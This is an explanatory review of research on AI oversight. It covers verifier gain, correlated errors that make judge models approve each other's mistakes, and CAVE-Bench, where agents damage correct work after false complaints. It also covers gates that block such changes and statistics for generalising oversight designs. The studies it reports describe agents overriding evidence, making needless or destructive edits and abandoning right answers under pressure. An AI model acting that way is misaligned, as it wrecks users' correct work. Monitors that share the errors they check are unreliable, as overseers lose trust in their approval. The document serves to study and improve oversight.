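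Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the score by 18 points, but Claude alone solved slightly more problems, at about half the cost per task ($0.23 compared with $0.44). The gain could therefore come entirely from Claude, the stronger model, solving the problems again. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts with no stronger model involved, which a second attempt or better formatting might explain. In one of the fixes that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude only removed formatting marks that stopped the test program from reading the solution.

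### A gain from oversight or from a better model

The difference between revision and the first model alone, x₂ − x₁, shows whether adding the second model improves the system, but very little about whether the second model is a good overseer. To show good oversight, revision also has to beat the second model working alone, under instructions that get the best out of it, and the same model given an empty draft. None of the weak-to-strong pairs in *Revision or Re-Solving?* clearly passed both tests.

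This matters most when the overseen model is the strongest one available. No stronger model can then redo the task, so a gain measured with a strong reviewer and a weak writer is poor evidence that revision would help in this case. The overseer has to contribute something other than a better answer of its own, such as recognising a bad answer.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured that ability with overseers that can only accept or reject. One model, the solver, answers a question, and a second model, the verifier, judges the answer. After each rejection, the solver makes a fresh attempt, until the verifier accepts. The verifier has a veto but can't substitute its own answer, although it can solve the problem privately and compare the results.

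With unlimited attempts, the final accuracy equals the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Lu and colleagues therefore define

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Precision is 54/66, or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's accuracy. If the verifier accepted 60% of wrong answers instead, precision would be 54/78, or 69%, and the gain would fall to 9 points. Lu and colleagues compared this gain with the improvement from real retries for 144 solver–verifier pairs, and it predicted the improvement well when they allowed up to ten attempts.

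One study tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of tasks, including maths, Sudoku and factual questions. Gains from verification were smallest when a model verified its own answers, slightly larger when it verified another model from the same family (such as two sizes of Qwen3) and largest across families. False acceptances seem to be the reason. Better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

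Checking their own answers brought almost no gain for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which already do some checking as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Verification also helped more with maths and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

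The advantage of a verifier from another family is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because each average covers different solvers. For a strong verifier, the solvers from other families include many weak models, which leave more errors to reject. In the example above, the same verifier would add only 6 points if the solver were right 90% of the time. Errors by strong models may also be harder to notice, as *Variation in Verification* (2025) found.

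Lu and colleagues found more direct evidence that resemblance matters. They scored how similar two models' written solutions were in 108 pairs of models from different families. When the solutions were more similar, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and the gain was smaller. So two models from different companies can still be a poor match if they solve problems in the same way.

### Measuring shared errors

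An overseer that makes the same mistake as the overseen model will tend to approve it. Counting how often two models agree isn't a good measure of this, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

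Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 60% of the time would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions. They would both be wrong on 16%, and choose the same one of the three wrong options on a third of those, or 5.3%. Expected agreement is therefore 41.3%. If they actually agree on 65%, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.40. Zero means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

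Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without access to the correct ones. All nine judged models that resembled them more generously. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The researchers stress that this doesn't establish causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

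They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, independently found the same trend. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about two points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five.

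### Does a different company help?

Among newer models, which company made a model seems to matter even less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and measured how strongly their errors correlated. On one set of questions, the average correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07.

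Correlated errors reduce how much evidence a group of judges provides. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For GPT, Claude and Grok together, ρ was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

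Two other 2026 studies also suggest that agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove an answer is correct. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models in a pool failed together more often than their pairwise correlations would predict, even when the pool had only one model from each company. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to GPQA questions with high confidence.

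These findings don't rule out a benefit from using a second company's model, because models whose errors only partly overlap can still catch some of each other's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers had to list errors, so writing a better document of their own would not have improved their results. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

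Which reviewer did better also depended on the material. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on programs (40.7 vs. 37.2) and much worse on tutorials (24.5 vs. 42.1). Song didn't test whether these differences were significant.

Language may account for some of GPT-5.4's advantage. In the main comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, although the documents were in Korean and the scoring program looked partly for Korean keywords. GPT-5.4 may also be the better reviewer. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

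## An agent told to correct work that was already right

When an overseer wrongly criticises correct work, the harm depends on how the overseen model responds. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this for 14 models in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Each agent started with correct work and then received a complaint blaming that work for a problem it hadn't caused. In the same harness, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.06%.

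### A complaint the agent can't check

The benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in six areas, including programming, server operations and banking. In 172 tasks, the agent takes over finished work with records explaining it. In the other 193, the agent first does the work itself, and the run counts only if the result is correct. The agent then receives a complaint about the work, which may come from a colleague, a project document, a misleading log or doubts in the agent's own notes. The complaint doesn't specify a fix, so any change is the agent's choice.

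The agent never has access to the facts that would refute the complaint. They might be in a partner company's system, for instance. The workspace holds only weaker evidence, such as the reasons for the original decision. For Mao and colleagues, the right response is therefore to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

A program measures harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on whatever the agent leaves behind. In one task, the correct code divides sums of money without losing a cent. The replay makes 12 even splits and 5 weighted ones, and all 17 succeed with the original code. If the agent's rewrite breaks only the weighted splits, the harm is 5/17, or 29%. A run counts as damaged if at least one event fails.

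The experiment has no control in which the agent carries on without a complaint. Agents presumably seldom wreck finished work unprompted, so the complaint probably caused the damage in most of the damaged runs.

### Accepting the blame or overriding the evidence

The table shows how often each model damaged correct work in Claude Code, and what it did before damaging it. The third column covers cases where the agent accepted at least part of the blame without making full use of the evidence. The fourth covers cases where it cited the evidence for the existing work and then damaged the work anyway. The last covers cases where it did neither.

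| Model | Damaged runs | Accepted blame | Overrode evidence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 4.2% | 11.5% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.8% | 5.7% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 13.7% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% | 20.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Hy3 | 30.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 4.7% |
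| Qwen3.7 Plus | 37.7% | 22.3% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.7% | 27.6% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 35.2% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.2% | 37.5% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 54.3% | 49.9% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 56.9% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% | 45.3% | 6.8% | 7.9% |

Most rows cover about 350 runs, so chance could move a figure by up to five points, and neighbouring models may be in the wrong order. GLM-5.2's row covers only 280 runs, because it got the initial work right in 108 of the 193 tasks that required it. The damage was usually substantial. On average, about half of the later events failed in the runs that Claude Sonnet 5 damaged, and 79% failed in those that MiniMax-M2.7 damaged.

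An agent can override evidence it has understood, as Hy3 did. It had correctly removed some files that a project policy classed as clutter. After the complaint, it noted that the policy required outside confirmation before anyone treated such files as needed. It then restored one without that confirmation as a "reversible stopgap", and 30% of the later events failed.

Claude Sonnet 5 overrode the evidence about as often as MiniMax-M2.7 did but hardly ever accepted the blame, so overriding makes up most of its few failures. This is a simpler reading of the table than Mao and colleagues' conclusion that greater capability moves the failure from what an agent says to what it does. When Sonnet had made full use of the evidence, it damaged the work 8% of the time, compared with 19% for MiniMax-M2.7. General ability doesn't explain the order of the models well, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model,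 damaged the work in nearly half its runs.

The split between the columns is less certain than the totals. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether agents accepted blame and whether they used evidence, and it agreed with human experts in 85% and 88% of 60 audited runs, respectively. The replay agreed with them in 95% of those runs.

Many models damaged work they had just finished more often than work they had taken over. Grok 4.5 damaged 36% of the work it had just finished and 18% of the work it had taken over. Qwen3.5-9B showed the opposite pattern, with 51% for work it had just finished and 70% for work it had taken over. The two groups contain different tasks, so authorship may not be the cause of these differences.

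### The same model in four harnesses

Mao and colleagues also ran three of the models in OpenCode, Codex and Hermes, which offer different tools and ways to delegate work. Grok 4.5 damaged 27% of runs in Claude Code but 43% in OpenCode, 37% in Codex and 40% in Hermes. MiniMax-M3 damaged the most runs in Claude Code, at 42%, compared with 33% in OpenCode, 35% in Codex and 30% in Hermes. A developer comparing the two models would therefore prefer Grok in Claude Code and MiniMax in the other three.

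Grok used the evidence about equally well in every harness, so most of its extra damage came from acting on the complaint more often. A harness can also prevent damage by accident. In one Hermes run, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the blame and told a helper agent to make the change, but the run ended before the helper did anything.

GPT-5.6 Sol's overall damage rate stayed between 48% and 50%, but the results of many individual tasks changed. About 10% of tasks were safe in Claude Code and damaged in Codex, while 8% went from damaged to safe. Some of these would probably have changed on a second run in the same harness, but the experiment doesn't measure how many.

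### Three countermeasures and no consistent winner

Mao and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the damage:

- The evidence rule is an instruction. Before undoing verified work, the agent must present new evidence from the workspace that somebody else could check.
- The action gate is a veto. The harness withholds destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms the request a second time.
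- The signal gate is the same veto, but it switches on only when the recent transcript suggests that the agent is accepting false blame or ignoring the evidence.

The table gives the share of runs damaged under each one, with the lowest in bold.

| Model and harness | No countermeasure | Evidence rule | Action gate | Signal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | | | | |
| Claude Code | 48.2% | 11.7% | 10.0% | **6.8%** |
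| OpenCode | 49.7% | 16.7% | **13.3%** | 23.4% |
| Codex | 49.9% | 31.7% | 16.7% | **10.0%** |
| Hermes | 47.9% | 13.3% | 16.6% | **8.3%** |
| **MiniMax-M3** | | | | |
| Claude Code | 41.7% | **5.1%** | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| OpenCode | 32.7% | **6.8%** | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Codex | 35.0% | 11.7% | **6.8%** | 8.3% |
| Hermes | 30.0% | 8.3% | **5.1%** | 13.4% |

Over all eight combinations, the signal gate reduced the average share of failed events the most, from 34.4% to 8.9%. That is a 74% reduction, compared with 72% for the action gate and 67% for the evidence rule. But the signal gate was the best choice in only three combinations, all with GPT-5.6 Sol.

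For GPT-5.6 Sol, the signal gate was 7 points better than the action gate in Codex and 10 points worse in OpenCode. Each figure is based on about 350 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The harness changed which gate worked better for the same model. The ranking also differed between models within Hermes, where the signal gate was about 8 points better for GPT-5.6 Sol and the action gate was about 8 points better for MiniMax-M3.

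The paper doesn't explain these reversals. The action gate has the lowest worst-case damage rate, at 16.7% of runs, compared with 23.4% for the signal gate and 31.7% for the evidence rule. This advantage may matter more to a developer than the tiny difference between the gates' averages.

These results don't measure the harm the countermeasures would do when a complaint is justified, because every complaint in the benchmark is false. A gate that blocked every change would therefore score perfectly. The evidence rule could be especially harmful because it accepts only evidence from the workspace, so the agent would have to ignore a correct complaint if the proof were in a partner's system. The action gate allows a second confirmation, but a mistaken colleague may well confirm. The signal gate checks for the same failures that the benchmark scores, so it might do worse elsewhere.

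### False alarms multiplied by compliance

A mistaken complaint disrupts correct work only if the overseer makes it and the model then acts on it badly. Suppose the overseer criticises a share f of the right outputs, and the model spoils a share a of those. Suppose it also criticises a share t of the wrong outputs, and the model repairs a share b of those. If the model changes nothing without criticism, the disruption rate d is f × a and the recovery rate r is t × b. The formula for the net effect, with p as the failure rate, then becomes

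net effect = p × t × b − (1 − p) × f × a

The false-alarm rate *f* varies between overseers as much as *a* varies between agents. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI to review descriptions of clinical research methods. Both companies' models almost never passed a flawed description as sound, but Anthropic's models recommended major revision for 14.5% of the sound descriptions, and OpenAI's models did so for 48.8%. These rates were higher in the companies' consumer apps.

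The next table combines these figures with two models' damage rates from CAVE-Bench. The table is only an illustration, because the experiments are unrelated. It assumes that 20% of outputs are wrong and that the overseer catches all of them. Each entry is the share of wrong outputs the model would have to repair for the revision step to break even.

| Overseer's false-alarm rate | Model spoils 12.5% (as Claude Sonnet 5 did) | Model spoils 48.2% (as GPT-5.6 Sol did) |
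|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 7% | 28% |
| 48.8% | 24% | 94% |

A revision step does not need to fix many errors to be worthwhile if the overseer rarely rejects correct work or the model rarely changes it when told to. But if the overseer often rejects correct work and the model usually complies, the step will almost certainly do harm. Testing the overseer and the model separately, with a pass mark for each, could miss this combined effect.

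At the other extreme, if an overseer never raises false alarms, it doesn't matter whether a model complies with mistaken criticism. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave three Claude models five correct code changes to "review and fix", with 25 runs per model. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the new feature. With an external checker that found nothing to fix, all three models left the code unchanged in every run. The difference is very large, though five code changes are a small sample and a needless edit doesn't always break anything.

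### Does ready compliance help when the complaint is right?

Experiments give only weak support to the idea that a model that gives in easily gains more from justified complaints, which would offset some of the harm. CAVE-Bench can't test this. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a user either suggested a wrong answer to a model that was right or gave a note with real evidence to a model that was wrong.

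| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but they differ far more in the share of right answers they abandoned than in the share of wrong answers they corrected. Llama-3.2-3B abandoned four times the share of right answers that Qwen3-8B did, but corrected only 10 percentage points more of its wrong ones. The models also started with different errors, so even that small advantage may not come from compliance.

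*Room to Reconsider* allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same vague challenge after right and wrong answers. With up to 1,024 tokens for a reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. OLMo-2 7B abandoned more (19.7%) and corrected fewer (33.7%), the reverse of what the trade-off predicts. When told it was wrong, a chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

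So the data support measuring false alarms and compliance together, but compliance needs separate figures for mistaken and justified complaints, because a developer can't infer the second from the first.

Making a single model less willing to change its answers, though, often reduces both harmful changes and useful corrections. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found that showing Qwen3.5-27B its earlier reasoning helped it keep right answers when someone suggested a wrong one. But when the suggestion was correct, the same method reduced the share of wrong answers that the model fixed, from 80% to 23%.

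Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found a similar trade-off with bug reports. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, which the agents could check by running the code. Five models still made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was gone, raised the share of cases in which it correctly left the code alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. But when the code was only partly fixed, the same instruction raised the share of cases in which it wrongly did nothing from 77.3% to 93.6%. Asking it to reproduce the bug without saying that it could leave the code alone made needless edits more common.

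An agent may be less likely to abandon correct work if it records its reasoning before reading criticism. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models write down their main claims, their evidence and their confidence before they saw any criticism. On expert-level questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned 70.2% of its right answers after mistaken criticism, but only 14.9% when it had written the record first. Gemini 4.0 Argon had less room to improve, and its rate fell from 7.5% to 6.2%. Writing the record after reading the criticism hardly helped. Bui reports that agents with the earlier record still accepted valid corrections, whereas agents told to be stubborn rejected them.

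Justified criticism can also make work worse if the agent changes more than it needs to. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one reviewer raised three valid points about a code change. Claude Sonnet changed four lines when it was given only a summary of these points, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. When it was given the full explanation, it changed 113 lines and the code passed only eight. Letting the agent skip any fix it wasn't confident about eliminated Sonnet's worst failures but made little difference for Claude Opus, a stronger model.

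## Testing whether an oversight design carries over to another model

In the experiments on mistaken complaints, which of two gates worked better depended on both the model and the harness. A developer who wants to use one of those gates on another model needs to know whether the tested models really responded differently, and how far their results apply to an untested model. Medical statisticians have long faced similar problems, because a drug may work for some groups of patients but not others. Many of their methods apply here.

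### Other explanations for a gap between models

Chance is the most common alternative explanation when an oversight design appears to affect two models differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels out because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Prediction noise is then usually the larger of the two, so repeating the runs can make a comparison much more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions and realistic assumptions about their difficulty. If each model answers every question ten times instead of once, the smallest difference the test can reliably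 detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Published error bars can be too narrow. On a reading test, Miller found that the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) tripled after accounting for several questions being about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. In the HotPotQA results of Vasudev and colleagues, the ranges labeled as 95% confidence intervals are just the lowest and highest scores among the runs, such as 66% to 74% for GLM without a critic. The range of three runs contains an agent's median score only 75% of the time.

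Ceilings can also create a gap between models, because a step with the same recovery and disruption rates does less for a model that rarely fails, as with the two invented refund agents. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes the same complication in medicine, where researchers can measure an effect on a yes-or-no outcome in several ways.

A model that rarely succeeds at a task has little room to get worse, so testing on that task can miss harm from the critic. The critic lowered MiniMax's score by 26 points on HotPotQA and by almost nothing on ALFWorld, but MiniMax completed only 16% of the ALFWorld chores, so its score there could fall by at most 16 points. Vasudev and colleagues also tried the critic on 30 programming tasks that allowed only one attempt at a fix. MiniMax solved none of them under any condition, so its unchanged score is no evidence that it tolerates interruptions.

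An agent's results also depend on the set-up around the model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the agent's strategy setting moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one setting, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another, and came last under a third. The set-up can also affect the prices agents choose. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, agents that set a price every round from the full price history could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a spread of possible prices moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

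*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) seems to point the other way, since its average scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses. But an oversight step is part of the harness, so whether it carries over depends on how particular models respond to particular harnesses, which averages don't show. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the agreement between two harnesses' rankings of models, where 1 is perfect agreement, and its estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. It also counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, which is sensible for tests of oversight too.

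### Significant on one model but not on another

Even when the set-up is identical, readers can easily infer a difference between models that the data don't support. On HotPotQA, the calibrated warning lowered Qwen's score by 7.3 points and GLM's by 3.7. Vasudev and colleagues could reliably detect effects of about 5 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 2 points for each effect. Qwen's loss is then 3.7 standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant, while GLM's is 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A reader might conclude from this, without enough evidence, that the warning harms Qwen and not GLM.

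To check this, one has to test the difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction test:

z = (effect on A − effect on B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Qwen lost 7.3 points under the warning and GLM lost 3.7, each with a standard error of 2 points. The gap between them is (7.3 − 3.7) / √(2² + 2²) = 3.6 / 2.8, or about 1.3 standard errors. If the warning affected both models equally, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five. MiniMax lost 27.3 points, 20 more than Qwen. That gap is about seven standard errors, so MiniMax does respond differently to the warning.

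Mistaken conclusions of this kind are common. Suppose a step has exactly the same effect on two models, and each experiment has a probability w of finding it significant. The probability that exactly one of them does is

2 × w × (1 − w)

This is 50% when w is 50%, as in the example of male and female subjects in *p value variability and subgroup testing*. It is still 32% when w is 80%, a common target for experiments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, therefore recommends assessing whether the effects differ from each other and reporting the size of the difference with a confidence interval. It cites a survey in which only 42% of the trial reports with subgroup analyses used an interaction test.

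Interaction tests often miss real differences, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a step carries over. If two effects have the same standard error, the difference between them has a standard error 1.4 times as large. Detecting a 5-point difference between models therefore takes twice as many tasks per model as detecting a 5-point effect on one of them. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* notes that researchers sometimes relax the significance threshold from 5% to 10% for this reason, and advises them to agree on the threshold in advance.

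A claim that two designs swap rank between models has to meet a stricter standard, because the gap between them must be clearly positive on one model and clearly negative on the other. Mao and colleagues' comparison of two gates in the Hermes harness meets this standard. The gap was 8.3 points in opposite directions for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, and with about 350 runs behind each figure, both gaps are more than three standard errors from zero. The reversal between veto and revision in Anto and Vazquez's pricing market may be just as real, but their abstract doesn't give the figures needed to test it.

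### The tested models as a sample

An interaction test compares only the models in the experiment, and extending its result to other models risks what *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls the fixed-effect fallacy. The psychologist Herbert Clark described this fallacy in 1973, when researchers were testing people on a few words and drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for the choice of people but not the choice of words, so a result could hold for the tested words and fail for others.

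Which choices an analysis should allow for depends on the claim. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats six models as fixed and the questions as a random sample. That suits somebody choosing among those six. To predict the effect of an oversight step on a seventh model, an experimenter has to treat the models as a sample too:

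effect on model m = μ + bₘ

Here μ is the average effect across all models of interest, and bₘ is how far model m's effect departs from that average. The standard deviation of these departures, τ, measures how much the true effect varies across models.

The analysis needs to let each model have its own response to the step as well as its own starting score. One analysis in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) lets only the starting score vary. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how well models handle different languages, gives each of its seven models its own sensitivity to how a language breaks into tokens. With so few models, τ is hard to estimate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* describes its estimate of the variation between six models as very imprecise.

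Running more tasks doesn't solve this problem. The effects of calibrated rollback on HotPotQA in the three models have a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so their average has a standard error of 13.9 / √3, or 8.0. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the error in each model's result but barely reduce the error in the average. Testing six models with the same spread would reduce it to 5.7. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit when they ranked models that had run in only a few harnesses. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the ranking by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

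Testing a step on only a few models can't even establish whether it generally helps or harms. If the step were equally likely to help or harm any given model, three models would all move in the same direction 25% of the time. At least six models are needed for a unanimous result to be significant at the 5% level, since the probability of six agreeing by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) distinguishes claims about particular models from claims about models in general. It tested 14 models on security-related requests to see whether giving a request a Korean setting changed the effect of writing it in Korean. Three models showed this interaction, or two after correcting for the 14 tests. Ten of the 14 estimates pointed in the same direction, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18), so the paper reports an effect in a few models and no general shift. The developer's country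 did little to predict which models would show the effect, since only two of the four Korean-developed models did.

### Predicting the effect on a fourth model

A prediction interval gives the range in which the result for one new model should fall. For K tested models with an average effect x̄ and a standard deviation s, a 95% interval is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's difference from the average, and 1/K accounts for the uncertainty in the average. The multiplier t accounts for having estimated s from only a few models.

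Calibrated rollback changed the three models' HotPotQA scores by −2.3, −1.6 and −26.0 points, an average of −10.0. With a standard deviation of 13.9 and a t value of 4.30, the 95% prediction interval for another model is −10 ± 69, or about −79 to +59 points. (The paper's summary table gives −25.5 instead of −26.0 for MiniMax, which changes the average to −9.8, the standard deviation to 13.6 and the interval to −77 to +58.) Part of this range is impossible, since a model that answers 65% of the questions correctly can't gain more than 35 points, but the possible part still includes large gains and large losses.

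Statisticians disagree about the multiplier. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* proposes a larger one for combining clinical trials, based on K − 2 instead of K − 1. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* finds no convincing theoretical basis for that choice and notes that one software package uses the normal distribution by default.

| Multiplier | Interval for a fourth model |
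|---|---|
| Normal distribution (1.96) | −41 to +21 |
| t distribution based on K − 1 (4.30) | −79 to +59 |
| t distribution based on K − 2 (12.71) | −214 to +194 |

The first interval is too narrow because its calculation treats a standard deviation estimated from three models as exact. The last extends far beyond any possible change in a success rate. All three include zero, so none of them shows whether rollback would help or harm a fourth model.

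The calculation also depends on assumptions that probably don't hold. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that such intervals assume a bell-shaped distribution of effects. Two effects near −2 and one at −26 look more like results from two different kinds of model, although three results are too few to tell. The calculation also assumes that the fourth model comes from the same population as the first three and works with the same critic, harness and type of task. Developers usually want a prediction for a newer and stronger model, which may not belong to that population.

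Results from different models may also not be independent, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examines pooling models' estimates of statistical quantities. In a simulation of simple pooling, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 70% of the time with one answer per model, and 33% with ten. The extra answers narrowed the interval but didn't reduce each model's bias. Grouping the answers by model reduced the problem, but it couldn't remove an error shared by all of a developer's models. For the same reason, testing a design on three versions of Claude would give less information about models in general than testing it on three unrelated models.

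Results from a closely related model may still be a better guide than the average across models, but they can also be misleading. In tests by Mao and colleagues, Kimi K2.7 Code damaged correct work in 52% of runs and Kimi K3 in 23%.

Testing more models narrows the interval only up to a point. If the spread stayed at 13.9 points, the margin would fall from ±69 points with three models to ±33 with ten, but it could never fall below ±27 because the remaining uncertainty would come from real differences between models. To get a narrower margin than that, a developer needs either a measurable trait that predicts how a model will respond or a test of the model itself.

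### When the model improves and the overseer is a person

The same uncertainty arises when the human overseers stay the same but the model they check becomes more capable. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. This suggested that ordinary conversation could help people oversee a model that knew more than they did.

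*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and suggests a simpler explanation for part of the benefit. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they ended in a right answer and 5.6 when they ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all.

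This strategy can beat both partners without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model alone scores 60%. If the person defers whenever they don't know, and the model is equally accurate on all questions, the pair scores 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76%. With k as the share of answers the person knows and a as the model's accuracy, the gain over the model alone is

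k × (1 − a)

Human oversight adds 16 points here, but only 2 points if the model's accuracy rises to 95%. If the stronger model's remaining errors all fall on questions the person can't answer, the gain is zero. A developer who assumed that the 16-point gain measured on the weaker model would carry over would badly overestimate the gain for the stronger one.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations. The pattern appeared again in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY, where people answered questions about long stories under a time limit. Recchia and colleagues think deferring only when one doesn't know the answer was less useful there, because people had no time to read the story and so seldom knew the answer.

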